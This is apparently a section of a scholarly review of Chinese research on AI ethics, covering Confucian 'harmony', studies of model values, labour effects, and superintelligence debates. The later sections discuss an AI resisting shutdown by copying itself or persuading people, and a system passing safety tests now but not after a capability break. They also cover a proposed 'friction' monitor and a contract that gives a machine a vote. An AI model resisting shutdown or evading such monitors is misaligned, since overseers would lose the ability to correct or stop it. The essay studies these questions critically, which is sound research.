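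### Harmony without uniformity

The triad is part of the classical background of harmony, but the phrase that authors apply most directly to conflicts of value is "harmony without uniformity" (he er butong, 和而不同), from Confucius's saying about the noble man. In the *Zuo Tradition*, an early chronicle, the minister Yan Ying explains the difference to his duke by comparing harmony to a soup. A cook combines fish or meat with water, vinegar and salt, adds what is missing and tempers what is too strong. Uniformity would be like seasoning water with more water, and nobody would want to eat the result. Yan Ying says that a minister who always agrees with his ruler is just as useless, and that a minister should point out what is wrong in a plan the ruler likes and what is right in one the ruler dislikes.

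Harmony in this sense needs disagreement, but it also aims to blend differences into one whole, as a soup blends its ingredients. In *Soup, harmony, and disagreement*, David Wong (2020) asks whether this ideal can work in a society whose members have different ideas of a good life. He looks for ways harmony and freedom can support each other, but accepts that they may always come into conflict.

At a forum near Confucius's birthplace in July 2025, Kanaev Ilya, a Russian visiting scholar at Shandong University, called harmony without uniformity a crucial framework for developing AI, according to China Daily (2025). He wanted shared ethical guidelines that would still preserve cultural diversity. *Navigating AI Value Conflicts*, a paper by Xie Xinyu, a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, turns the phrase into a legal procedure. It proposes replacing the search for one correct set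 of values with rules for negotiating between different ones, with minimum standards that apply to everyone. An engineer could use the result because it would specify which values apply in which setting and who can change them.

*Flames* (2023), a test of value alignment for Chinese-language models, includes harmony among the virtues a model should understand. It defines harmony as minimal intervention, letting things develop naturally, inner peace and unity with the cosmos. This is closer to Daoism than to Yan Ying's cook, who intervenes constantly. *Flames* also includes zhongyong (中庸), usually translated as "the mean", and argues that many people mistake it for mere compromise and forget that its goal is greater harmony. A model could learn one of these meanings of harmony and misapply another.

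In a talk in Hong Kong, *Value Alignment: Consensual, Agonistic, and/or Harmonious?*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2024) compared Confucian harmony with two other models of value alignment. Wong, who co-edited a book on Confucian ethics of technology, argued that most discussion of which values to build into AI assumes the first model, a search for consensus. The second comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that every consensus excludes somebody and that democracy should turn enemies into opponents who respect each other's right to disagree.

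The table applies the models to a case that is not Wong's, in which a brother and sister ask a chatbot whether to move their elderly mother into a care home. The sister thinks children should look after their parents themselves, but her brother disagrees.

| Model | What it looks for | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Principles that everyone accepts | Say that the mother must be safe and that her wishes count, and give no view on the rest |
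| Contest | Opposed views that stay open to challenge | Set out the case for each side and let the family challenge any assumption it makes |
| Harmony | Differences that adjust to one another | Suggest an arrangement in which mother, daughter and son each do part, and change it if it stops working |

Harmony works well here because the family has to go on living together and can share the work. It works less well when a choice cannot be divided, such as whether the police may use facial recognition at a protest, where contest at least makes clear who has lost. Doubts about consensus also appear in English-language research, where Leibo and colleagues question the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics (*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy and polychrome quilt*).

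In *AI for Datong*, another of his Confucian proposals, Pak-Hang Wong uses the ideal of datong (大同), or "great unity", to ask what those who build AI owe to later generations. Zhang, Zhang and Sui (2025), of Peking Union Medical College, apply Confucian ethics to medical AI.

### Who decides, and what the classics can prove

Appeals to harmony can hide who has power. In Yan Ying's story, which compares harmony to a soup, the ruler still makes the decision. Chinese internet users have long joked that a censored post has "been harmonised". In *The Confucian Counsellor*, Dellios and Ferguson warn that AI is becoming a tool for "harmonising" and controlling society artificially. They blame a revival of Legalism, the ancient school that favoured strict laws and punishments, and offer Confucian values as a counterweight.

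The Berggruen Institute essay gives an older case, which it calls "Confucian camouflage". In the eleventh century, the chancellor Wang Anshi introduced partly compulsory state loans and presented them as help for the poor, although their interest was meant to increase the government's income. To limit power more directly, the essay proposes an arrangement based on the ancient "well-field" system, in which eight families farmed their own plots and worked a ninth for the landowner. The landowner took the ninth plot's harvest as tax and needed no records of the other eight. Similarly, local communities would keep their own data, and central authorities and large companies would collect much less. It is easier to check whether someone has collected data than whether a society is harmonious.

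Conventional alignment has the same problem of hidden power. Huang, Papyshev and Wong (2024), in *Democratizing Value Alignment*, call human feedback and Constitutional AI "authoritarian" because some people have far more influence than others and the process lacks transparency. But a company's list of principles at least looks like somebody's choice, while "harmony" suggests that everybody has already agreed. Xie's procedures would help if people could appeal outcomes they dislike, though whoever drafts the procedures would still have power.

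Song Bing's claim that classical traditions make Chinese people less afraid of AI is hard to reconcile with details in Song's own essay, *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*. Song writes that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in industrialising China, and that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed of all, because robots that care for the elderly threaten family duties. Classical texts show which ideas are available to people today, but finding out what people believe requires surveys or their own writings.

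Zeng and colleagues quote Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian, to explain how training data brings both good and evil into an AI, but they still fear an irreversible catastrophe. Only two of Xia's 27 references are to Chinese philosophers, and another is to an English-language article by Friederich that had already proposed "symbiosis, not alignment" as a goal for liberal democracies. Sun and Wang write of balance rather than harmony, and they end with the Greek origin of the word "ethics". The Berggruen Institute essay describes its Confucianism as keeping "minimal fidelity" to the early Confucians' intentions.

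### How often authors use the word

There seems to be no reliable count of papers on the ethics of language models that use the idea of harmony. Several surveys map the literature by keyword or topic. The largest, *Research Status, Frontier Evolution and Governance Countermeasures of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, covers 1,365 CNKI papers from 2014 to 2024. A 2025 keyword analysis of 486 core-journal papers on generative AI highlights subjects including human-machine collaboration, higher education and data security, and a topic model from the same year highlights education, risk governance and content services. Neither mentions harmony among its main findings. *Research progress in AI ethics risk based on CiteSpace*, however, reports that Chinese research stresses human-machine coexistence and consensus on values.

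In a sample of 15 Chinese papers on alignment or AI ethics from 2024 to 2026, at least five use "harmony" or "harmonious" in their abstracts, though the sample gives only a rough idea of how common the words are. Xia hopes for the harmonious coexistence of human and machine values, and Lin and Chang hope for harmonious development. Chu, Xia and Wu look forward to a harmonious digital future; Liu, Guo and Yu (2025) to harmonious relations between people and machines in medicine; and Xu Weizhi (2025) to a harmonious publishing industry. All five abstracts present harmony as a hoped-for result, usually in the last sentence, and none connects it with the Confucian classics.

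The sample is not random, and some of the searches that produced it included the word, so the true share may be well below a third. Abstracts also omit what authors discuss only in the body of a paper. Other authors use different words for similar ideas. Xu Yingjin calls his balance between preconception and prejudice an Aristotelian mean, and Wu Yingping (2025), writing on out-of-control AI, wants to rebuild an "ethical order".

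The word "harmony" does not always have a Confucian meaning. *Whose Values Are AI Models Aligning With?*, a review of research on culture and AI by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), places harmony beside stability under "security", one of the values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz considers universal. A narrower search for "harmony without uniformity" together with "alignment" returned 19 results. Only one was a Chinese paper with a clearly Confucian argument, the article on medical AI by Zhang, Zhang and Sui.

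## 2024 to 2026: sociologists study models as participants in society

Most of the philosophers who wrote about alignment and harmony collected no data. Xu Yingjin judged DeepSeek's values by asking it a few questions of his own. In 2024, social scientists began to measure some of what philosophers and lawyers had only argued about, including the values models express, the values people want in AI, and the effects of models on jobs and private life.

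### Models as quasi-social actors

Lü Liyuan, Li Yanhao and colleagues, public-policy researchers at Tsinghua University, made the most systematic attempt to study models as participants in society in *From discourse to behavior* (2025). The Chinese title echoes advice from the *Analects* to listen to what people say and watch what they do. Lü and colleagues call large language models "quasi-social actors" because models now take part in daily life and work, for example as the "AI civil servants" that Shenzhen has begun to use.

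The paper accepts that models lack the biological basis of human behaviour. It follows the Turing test in considering only whether a machine's behaviour resembles a person's, and it borrows from research on animal behaviour, where a biologist can study how ants cooperate without deciding whether ants have minds. The approach therefore does not settle whether ChatGPT is a new kind of being, as Wang Jinlin claimed in 2023, or whether an AI could be a legal person.

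Lü and colleagues classify research on models' values along two dimensions. The scale of analysis is either a single model or a group of models. The logic of representation is either explicit, where a model responds directly to a statement about values, or implicit, where researchers infer its values from something else it does. Lü and colleagues try out all four resulting approaches.

| | Explicit: what models say | Implicit: what models do |
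|---|---|---|
| Single model | A questionnaire on nationalism | Pictures of workers from different provinces |
| Group of models | Chinese and American models' answers to a survey of social values | Sharing money with another party |

For the first approach, the researchers gave 30 models a questionnaire on nationalism and its opposite, political cosmopolitanism. Each model answered it 100 times, with the questions in a new random order each time. The models refused to answer about 13 per cent of the time on average, and the researchers left those refusals out. The models differed clearly in their average position and in how much their answers varied.

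For the second, they asked Janus-Pro-7B, a DeepSeek text-to-image model, for 100 pictures of workers from each of China's 31 provincial-level regions, changing only the region's name. A face-recognition program then estimated the ages of the people in the 3,100 pictures. After adjusting for the real average age of each region's workforce, they found that workers from a region with 1 per cent higher income per head looked 0.115 years younger. Workers from a region about as rich as Beijing looked roughly 15 years younger than those from one about as rich as Guizhou.

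The paper presents this as a way to study causes. Changing only the name shows that the name affects the picture, but not that wealth is the reason, because rich regions are also more urban and probably appear in different kinds of photographs.

The third approach compares groups. In one study that used questions from the World Values Survey, Chinese and American models both gave answers that favoured social change and social trust and opposed social control, though the American models' answers opposed it more strongly. The comparison cannot show how far training text, regulation or the surrounding society explains the difference. Refusals are another problem, because a model may decline exactly the questions its developers fear it will answer wrongly.

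The last example is the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. Six models each divided 100 yuan 100 times. The authors describe a model's satisfaction with keeping g yuan by a standard formula from economics:

U(g) = [b·gʳ + (1 − b)·(100 − g)ʳ]^(1/r)

Here b measures selfishness, from 0 to 1, and r sets how readily the player trades its own gain against the other's. The authors fix r at 0.5. For each value of b, they work out the best division and calculate how far the model's choices fall short of it. They then choose the b with the smallest average squared shortfall.

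People score about 0.6 for b in this game. Five of the six models scored close to that, but Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.75. With r at 0.5, raising b from 0.6 to 0.75 increases the best amount for a player to keep from about 69 yuan to 90. Like people, the models were less selfish when the other party was socially closer to them.

A different value of r could change these scores, and the paper recommends trying other formulas. The recipient was also imaginary and a model has no use for money, so the models may have repeated accounts in their training data of how people play a famous game. The word "group" also fits the example poorly, because only one party makes a choice.

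### Do a model's answers show its values?

Lü and colleagues assume that a model has stable values that a questionnaire can measure, but they also report evidence that makes this doubtful. A model's answers can change with the wording of a request, and earlier research supports Yi and Xie's warning that a model's stated opinions may not match what it writes freely.

Repeating a question 100 times reduces the effect of random variation, so the method is much better than a single conversation. But a steady average shows only that a model answers this question consistently. A better test would be whether a model's score predicts what it does in a different task, which the paper leaves for future research. Until that is tested, a questionnaire mainly measures how a model answers questionnaires, though this still matters when users ask a chatbot for its opinion.

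A study in *Acta Psychologica Sinica* by Dai Yiqing, Ma Xinming and Wu Zhen (2026) comes closer to such a test. It examined the stereotype that women are more empathetic than men. Six types of model showed this stereotype more strongly than human participants did, and it grew stronger when the researchers wrote in English or gave a female identity. The models also recommended university subjects and careers that require empathy to women, and ones that require less of it to men. A stereotype is not quite a value, but the models' advice was consistent with the stereotype they expressed. The subject is fairly new in this literature, since Zhu had found that Chinese authors wrote little about sexist algorithms before 2021.

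Some researchers want to go further and let models stand in for people. In a Peking University working paper, Hu Shiyun and Yi Junjian (2025) list simulating human decisions as one of four uses of language models in economics and management research. Lü and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that models' answers often match the human average but vary much less, so a simulated public would contain too few dissenters.

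### What the public wants from AI

Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and Zheng Yuhan, of Southeast University in Nanjing, questioned people directly for their *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public* (2025). It was the third paper in a special section on the ethical governance of AI, after Xia's paper on coexistence and one on "ethics washing", in which companies only pretend to behave ethically. According to the editor's note, the section was meant to make research more useful in practice.

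The study starts from value-sensitive design, the American researcher Batya Friedman's approach, in which engineers consider ethical values from the beginning of a design. In 2023 the researchers collected 1,052 valid responses online. Half of the respondents used AI often or daily, and about a quarter rarely or never used it. Respondents rated nine values from 0 to 5. They also rated AI's values in general for breadth, importance and persistence, and the researchers combined these three ratings into an overall measure of "value sensitivity".

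A statistical model then estimated how strongly each of the nine ratings went with overall sensitivity. Seven had a significant effect, in this order:

1. Transparency
2. Fair algorithms
3. Protection of jobs
4. Clear responsibility for harm
5. Human subjectivity
6. Emotional balance, meaning that AI responds to people's emotional needs
7. Value choice, meaning that AI's goals and decisions agree with human morals

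Information security and environmental protection had no significant effect. The last item on the list is close to value alignment, so the favourite subject of many scholars seems to rank near the bottom. Human subjectivity, which philosophers have worried about since 2023, ranks in the middle.

However, the ranking does not show which values people care about most. If every respondent rated information security at 4, that rating could not explain why some people are more sensitive than others, so its effect would be zero even though everyone cared about it. The average ratings of the nine values all lay between 3.48 and 3.79, which suggests that respondents found them about equally important. The authors nevertheless conclude that the public pays less attention to information security, and suggest that government measures may have worked. They also attribute the high sensitivity of respondents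 over 55 partly to worries about information security, which fits poorly with that conclusion.

Neither gender nor working in AI made a significant difference. Respondents under 18 and over 55 were more sensitive than those in between, and sensitivity rose with education. These differences may not hold for the whole country, because the authors recruited people partly through convenience and snowball sampling, in which respondents bring in others they know. The sample therefore cannot represent "the public", despite the authors' claim that it does. Tang Delong and colleagues (2025) had a better basis for claims about the public, since they studied attitudes to AI using data from China's fourteenth national sample survey of scientific literacy.

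### Weber and the new landlords

In *Digital governance in the AI era* (2026), Chen Yun, a scholar of comparative politics at Fudan University, diagnoses society's problems without presenting new data. Chen uses two terms from Max Weber that Cheng Cong and colleagues had applied to individual companies. Value rationality means judging whether a goal is right, and instrumental rationality means working out how to reach it efficiently. Weber feared that the pursuit of efficiency would create an "iron cage," a society that runs smoothly but whose people lose their freedom and sense of purpose.

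Chen sees two forms of alienation in the age of AI. One affects daily life, as algorithms increasingly decide what people buy, eat and want, and become "electronic parents" for adults. The other affects work and leads to "technofeudalism", a term that Chen takes from the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis and the French economist Cédric Durand. In this account, large platforms resemble medieval lords. They own the digital marketplaces where others trade, and they charge sellers rent, sometimes 30 per cent or more of a sale. Ordinary users work for them without pay by supplying posts and data. A driver who leaves one taxi app for another still depends on a platform.

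Most of this describes online shops, social media and taxi apps. It applies partly to language models, because many companies rent a model from a larger firm and depend on its prices and rules. But a company can also download an open model such as DeepSeek and run it without paying the developer, while a medieval tenant could not use land without paying rent. Chen does not discuss this difference.

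Chen's argument about jobs, which does not depend on the feudal comparison, is that each company may save money by replacing workers with AI, while society as a whole gets mass unemployment. It is like an open-air cinema, where one person who stands up sees better, but if everyone stands up, nobody does. From 2024, Chinese online retailers brought in AI customer service and cut many human staff, and shoppers seldom noticed that their convenience had put others out of work. Chen wants governments to step in, and describes proposals for a tax on robots and a campaign for companies to spend their savings from AI on retraining. Chen also prefers "appropriate" to "optimal" technology. East Asian farms, for example, mechanised only when workers had left for the factories.

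Some of Chen's supporting facts are weak. Chen cites Goldman Sachs as saying that AI will replace 300 million jobs, but the bank estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, which may change a job without ending it. Chen also describes a 3 per cent EU digital tax as if it were in force, although the member states never agreed on it and several passed their own taxes instead. Chen thinks that the two kinds of rationality only seem to conflict, and gives electric cars as an example of how they can be compatible. But they do conflict in the case of the customer-service staff who lost their jobs, and somebody has to decide who bears the loss.

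### Jobs and inequality

Researchers in sociology departments seem to have written less about the ethics of language models than philosophers and lawyers have. Lü's team works in public policy, Zhang Xueyi's team in a department of philosophy and science, and Chen in international relations. Statisticians, economists and psychologists have done much of the research on work and companionship. This impression is not based on a count of the journals. Sociologists may also study the same problems as questions of labour or class without calling them ethics.

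Zhang Yongxue, a sociologist at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is an exception. Zhang's *From automation technology to generative AI* (2025) is the English version of a 2024 article in *Sociological Studies*, a leading Chinese journal. Zhang compares two theories. If machines mainly replace workers, people should work fewer hours, but if managers use machines to control workers, hours should increase.

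A 2018 survey of 2,799 workers supported the second theory. Those whose workplaces used advanced automation worked 3.86 hours more a week and earned about 14 per cent less an hour. When Zhang Yongxue compared workers in similar firms and industries, the pay difference disappeared but the longer hours remained. It was mainly low-skilled workers who worked longer, while people in jobs that demand more thinking gained from the technology or were little affected.

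Language models may have a different effect. Zhang Yongxue applied an American index, which measures how much each occupation's tasks overlap with what these models can do, to a 2021 survey of 4,149 people in China. Women, young people, professionals and people with higher incomes were the most exposed, mainly in services. These results are a projection, because the survey predates ChatGPT. They also depend on Chinese jobs resembling American ones, and the index does not distinguish between a translator whom a model replaces and one whom it helps.

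Later studies used job advertisements to see what employers did after the models appeared. Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), statisticians at Beijing Normal University, analysed more than 550,000 postings by listed companies from the year before and the year after Chinese models came out. The share of jobs that models complement rose. Employers, especially those with more resources, also offered higher pay and asked for more education and experience. The researchers warn in their abstract that this could widen the gap between workers with different skills. He and Li (2026), labour economists in Beijing, found that demand fell faster for routine occupations, while pay and competition rose more in non-routine ones.

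*The social impact of generative LLM-based AI* (2025), published in the *Chinese Journal of Sociology*, suggests that AI may lead to a "post-knowledge society", in which knowledge matters less and personal relationships, social identity and soft skills matter more. The results above seem to conflict with this prediction, since employers have so far asked for more education. But the prediction concerns a longer period, and employers may ask for degrees simply because many graduates are looking for work.

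*Large language models affecting jobs* (Li 2025) gives figures from a report by Peking University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin. On the report's index of exposure for 2024, editing and translation scored 0.89, and office work in personnel, administration, finance and law scored 0.68. Hiring in the most exposed occupations fell between 2022 and 2024. A weak economy could explain part of that fall, so the comparisons over time by Liao and colleagues are stronger evidence. Job advertisements also don't show how many people lost jobs they already had.

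### Dependence on chatbots

There is less evidence about dependence, although it could affect many people. In their introduction to an essay by Hu Yong (2025), the editors of *China Youth Daily* reported that China had 249 million users of generative AI by December 2024 and warned about students' "AI dependence". Like Zhang Qingxiong, they were concerned about the loss of independent thinking, but they gave no measure of it.

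Emotional dependence has received more study, mostly outside sociology. In *Personality Meets the Machine*, Huang and Lan (2025) combined different kinds of data from Chinese users of AI friend or partner apps and identified trust and addiction as the main features of these relationships. Openness to new experience and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) both affected how close users felt to their companion. People who choose such an app may already differ from others, so the study cannot show how often ordinary chatbot users become dependent, or whether the app makes anxious people more anxious.

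Xin Yanyan (2026), of Fudan, treats "artificial intimacy" as a regulatory problem and compares how China and the United States govern it. Xin cites a market estimate that, as of July 2025, users had spent 221 million dollars on 337 profitable companion apps worldwide. The gap that the Interim Measures leave for adults matters because a companion's maker earns more the longer a user stays attached.

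## 2025 to 2026: superintelligence and loss of control

The six risk-and-remedy papers from 2024 did not cover the risk that an advanced AI system escapes human control. In 2025, leading humanities journals published articles on questions of this kind. Wei Yidong (2025), a philosopher at Shanxi University, wrote in *Academic Monthly* about a possible stage between mindless machines and conscious ones. In November, *Social Sciences in China*, one of the country's most prestigious journals, published a sixteen-page article on superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University. Yang also led two Fudan reports on the subject, published in spring 2025 and July 2026.

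Other scholars doubted that the subject deserved this attention. *Rethinking the Singularity Theory of Artificial Intelligence Based on ChatGPT* (2024) argues that people who expect machines to overtake humans mistake automatic behaviour for autonomy and overlook the capital that steers technology. Yang reports in a 2026 article that some scholars call superintelligence a new talking point or a form of entertainment. Yang agrees that industry is using the media to build up a vision of superintelligence, but thinks this criticism distracts from what superintelligence would mean for human existence.

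### One path or three breaks

Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, attacks the view that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages on one continuous path. Yang divides this view into four claims:

- The types of AI follow one another, as tools that keep improving.
- Machine intelligence rises steadily, first imitating people, then equalling them and finally surpassing them.
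- Researchers approach general AI as if climbing a ladder, with rungs such as programmable computers, machine learning and deep learning.
- Superintelligence is the last stage of the same evolution.

Yang connects these claims with the belief that AI is only a tool. If every new system is just a better tool, people stay in charge at every stage and can keep their present ethics. But Yang points out that "AI should assist people" is a norm, not evidence that AI only assists them.

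Yang compares the history of AI to a rock that has cracked but not yet split, and identifies three breaks in that history. The technical break is AI's change from a tool to an agent. Yang's example is RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot and can work out which object would serve as a makeshift hammer. Yang takes this as a sign of "a certain degree" of subjectivity and even as a possible route to machine consciousness. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second, since a machine could choose a makeshift hammer without experiencing anything.

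The philosophical break comes when a superintelligent machine becomes a knower in its own right. Human knowledge depends on perception and memory, while current models store information and learn mostly from what people have recorded. A machine that learned directly from the physical world, or from contact with other species, could gain knowledge that doesn't depend on human experience.

The ontological break concerns what exists and how people live. Zhao Tingyang, who rejected alignment because of his low opinion of human nature, had described AI as an "upgrade of being", meaning an invention that opens up new ways of life. Yang finds this term too weak for superintelligence and instead uses "leap of being", which is based on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's leap of faith.

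People owe a broken tool no explanation when they throw it away. In a thought experiment about switching off a superintelligence, however, the machine might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere, or try to talk people out of their decision. Yang hopes that a machine whose highest purpose was human beings would shut itself down when they asked, and prefers this to Zhao's proposed built-in bomb, which could fail.

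If Yang is right, ethics has to change in at least three ways. Rules that hold users responsible for a tool would no longer be enough once the machine chose its own steps. Tests on weaker systems would be poor evidence about stronger ones, because a system that lets people switch it off today might not do so after the break. People would also have to decide what they and the machines owe each other, and Yang suggests an "intelligent contract" that would benefit both.

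Yang also writes that the only trust people can place in a superintelligence may be unconditional, like Abraham's trust in God. This conflicts with the idea of a contract, which is useful because each side can hold the other to conditions. Unconditional trust is also dangerous when the machine might copy itself to avoid being switched off.

Someone who thinks progress is continuous could answer that gradual change often produces differences in kind. Yang compares the technical break to bubbles bursting in boiling water, but water heats up gradually before it boils, and a thermometer shows how close it is to boiling. Researchers can likewise measure how many steps a system takes without human approval. Wei's "quasi-mind", which interacts with people and performs cognitive tasks, also fills the gap between mindless and conscious AI.

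Self-driving cars show that lawmakers can set thresholds on a gradual scale without believing that the technology itself develops in jumps. Liang Zheng, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, discusses these cars in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* (24 July 2026). At level 2 of automation, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, while at level 4 the system does most of the driving and responsibility moves mainly to the system and the vehicle.

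This answers Yang's objection to existing rules but not the worry about testing, which depends on whether warning signs appear before a system becomes dangerous. Yang offers no measurements that could settle this. Yang ends by describing the article as philosophical speculation about possible futures, not an attempt to prove that superintelligence is possible.

### The Fudan report and "spherical" risk

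The Fudan group was less tentative in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report it prepared for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The report describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as increasingly a real problem and no longer only an imagined one.

Most of the twelve authors are philosophers or philosophy students at Fudan, whose interests include medieval philosophy, Marxism and medical ethics. The Chinese edition also lists a logician from Lanzhou University and a researcher on public attitudes to robots who advises a Norwegian university. Five of the nine expert advisers work on philosophy or ethics, including Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Fu Changzhen of East China Normal University, and Liu Yongmou, who had called alignment unnecessary and dangerous. The other four are two legal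 scholars, from Peking and Shenzhen universities, a communication scholar at Fudan, and the deputy head of a national institute for electronics standards. Two scientific advisers, from Fudan and the University of Manchester, work on language models and robotics. The report does not say which of its conclusions the advisers support.

The Fudan authors distinguish empirical risks, such as false answers and misuse, from existential ones. By "existential risk" they mainly mean a change in how people exist, rather than the usual English sense of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. They call this risk "spherical", a word taken from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argued that people always live inside shared spaces that form them. He described small "bubbles", such as that of mother and child; large "globes", such as nations; and "foam", the many connected but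 separate lives of modern society.

On this account, a person and an AI system can form a new shared space that gradually changes how the person thinks and feels. The danger therefore grows within the relationship, rather than coming from an outside event that can be assigned a probability. The report's main case is an American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and killed himself two months later. His father sued Google. The report says the chatbot imitated an intimate bond but could not bear the responsibilities of a partner, though it cites no source for its account of the conversations.

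The idea draws attention to harm that testing single answers would miss, because each reply may look harmless. It is less convincing as an account of superintelligence, since the case involves an ordinary commercial chatbot. The paper also concludes too quickly that the usual method of identifying, measuring and treating risks no longer works. A company could still measure how long people talk to a chatbot and how often they mention self-harm, and act on the results.

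### Two kinds of AI ethics, and a move towards law and code

The report divides AI ethics into two families. Technology-oriented ethics starts from the system and covers where people use it, what technical faults it has, how capable it is, and what can go wrong between design and retirement. Humanistic ethics covers how people interpret AI in a particular setting, who gains power from it, and how living with it changes them. For a self-driving car, the first approach would focus on making the system safe and liability clear, while the second would address the fact that a very reliable system makes drivers less alert, although they must be ready to take over. An engineer needs both to design a safe handover, so the division is more useful as a list of questions than as two separate fields.

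The authors think that AI ethics used to resemble an academic search for principles and suffered from a "congenital weakness", because principles bind nobody. They see three attempts to make up for this:

- Philosophers and lawmakers turn principles into law.
- Governments, companies and universities lend them institutional authority.
- Engineers write them into code that others can run and audit.

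Some evidence supports this. An appendix lists about 40 laws, strategies and guidelines from around the world, and in 2026 ten Chinese government departments issued trial measures for reviewing the ethics of AI. But the appendix is a collection of examples with no earlier period for comparison, so it cannot show how fast ethics is changing. The authors also report a movement in the opposite direction, with some jurists preferring softer laws that leave room for innovation.

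One table in the report sorts ethical topics by their effect on innovation. It lists value alignment and privacy as problems that engineers can solve, and fairness and the digital divide as problems that hold innovation back. The report's stated final aim in setting the ethical agenda is to make China strong in science and technology. That aim leaves little room to ask whether a technology should go ahead at all.

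### A contract with a superintelligence

The authors doubt that law, institutions and code will be enough for superintelligence, and they develop Yang's contract into a technical proposal. One part of the system would watch for moral "friction". It compares how badly the working model predicts each piece of text with how badly an ideal reference model does, and adds up the differences:

F = Σₜ [L(xₜ) − L*(xₜ)]

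xₜ is a piece of text, L is the working model's prediction error and L* is the reference model's. If F passes a threshold, the system stops and a second part examines the conflict. For example, one rule may require a robot to break down a door to save someone while another forbids it to damage property. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the second part marks the action as "both" required and forbidden and sets it aside. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public then decides, and its decision becomes a new rule.

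Stopping to ask is sensible, but F measures surprise rather than moral difficulty. An unfamiliar dialect could raise F without any moral problem, while a routine request to cheat a customer might leave it low. Because F is a running total, a long, harmless conversation could also pass the threshold. The paper sets a goal of catching at least 90 per cent of conflicts but reports no test of the system.

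The proposal is also unclear about who is in charge. According to the abstract, humans will keep the final decision, but a later chapter gives a superintelligence a vote on changes to the contract, equal to that of a person who rejects all technological enhancement. The authors reason that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a stronger machine would have no reason to obey. Their reasoning also implies that the machine would have no reason to obey a vote it had lost.

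The report ends its practical advice with a story from the *Han Feizi*. The physician Bian Que warns a duke that an illness is in his skin, then in his flesh, then in his stomach, but the duke ignores him until it reaches the marrow and nobody can cure it. The report concludes that regulators should follow how a risk develops and act while it is small. This is good advice, but it assumes that danger grows in stages, with warning signs, which is closer to the continuous view than to Yang's three breaks.

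### Reassuring people and enlarging their abilities

A supplement, *Reassurance and Enlargement* (Yang and Li Kaiyang, 2026), deals with AI that people already use. Its slogan, that AI should reassure people and enlarge them, comes from Tencent Research Institute. The authors name the institute as an invited partner but say they do not speak for Tencent.

Reassurance requires that people can understand the basis of an important decision, object to it or stop it, and trace who is responsible. Someone whom an algorithm refuses a loan, for example, should get an explanation and a human review. Enlargement means that AI extends what people can do without weakening their judgement, treating them as mere data, or taking over their search for meaning. Yang and Li propose a useful test: whether people can still handle similar problems without the AI. A school could apply it by having students write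 one essay with a chatbot and the next without one. The test is too strict for some tools, such as calculators, because few people mind losing their skill at long division.

The two goals, neither of which depends on superintelligence, make up for each other's shortcomings. A system that only reassures people may be safe but leave them no more capable, and one that only expands what they can do may be efficient but give them no way to appeal.

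### Possible, near, and a reason to slow down

Discussions of advanced AI often combine three claims: that people could lose control of it, that this could happen soon, and that development should therefore slow down. An author can accept one without the others. For example, a paper that only lists "uncontrollability" among the risks of AI makes just the first claim.

Scientists in China made the first claim well before Yang did. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three senior figures. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015 and was unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues proposed countermeasures against the risks of general AI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than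 themselves. He said in 2022 that people were already losing control of machines, even rudimentary ones, because nobody could reliably steer a neural network. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate.

Logogram finds the three men broadly reasonable but often vague about methods. It also notes that Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a reason to stress the danger.

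The *People's Daily* interviews from July 2026 show how far the subject had entered official media. Zhang Weiwei, of the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank, considers loss of control the risk most worth guarding against. Zhang sees autonomous weapons as the most immediate threat, because military secrecy makes it hard to check whether a person or a machine decides to attack. Zhang expects countries to agree most easily on preventing extreme outcomes, such as the enslavement of humanity. Wei Kai, who heads AI research at a state institute for information technology, gives more weight to fake content and emotional dependence.

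Liang says nobody can guarantee that AI will act as people intend. That year, some models had begun to find security flaws, carry out attacks and improve themselves, and people lacked effective ways to respond. Liang recommends research into how models work, and red lines like those for gene editing, where a ban lasts until people understand the consequences. For everything else, Liang favours "small steps, quickly taken", with guidance first and firm rules later. Liang also advises ordinary people to start using AI early.

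The table compares five positions.

| Author | Could people lose control? | Is it near? | Should development slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and the Fudan group | Yes | Superintelligence is becoming a real problem; no date | No call to slow; proposes a contract |
| Liang Zheng | Yes | Early signs in 2026 | Only where red lines apply |
| Zhang Weiwei | Yes | Already a threat in weapons | No general slowdown; wants shared limits |
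| Huang Tiejun | Yes | In 2024, expected human-level AI in about 20 years | Signed the 2023 call for a pause; later preferred stronger defences |
| Zhang Bo | Yes | Partly lost already | Restrict machines that surpass people |

All five accept the first claim. They disagree about the second, partly because they mean different things by control. Zhang Bo is describing existing neural networks that nobody can steer, while Yang is describing a future machine that resists being switched off. A general slowdown has the least support. Huang signed the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, but later said that one should build a stronger shield and not blunt the spear. Liu Yongmou comes close to supporting a slowdown when he calls for a stop to harmful lines of development. Chen Yun contrasts "effective accelerationism" with "superalignment" and rejects both utopian and doomsday stories about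 technology.

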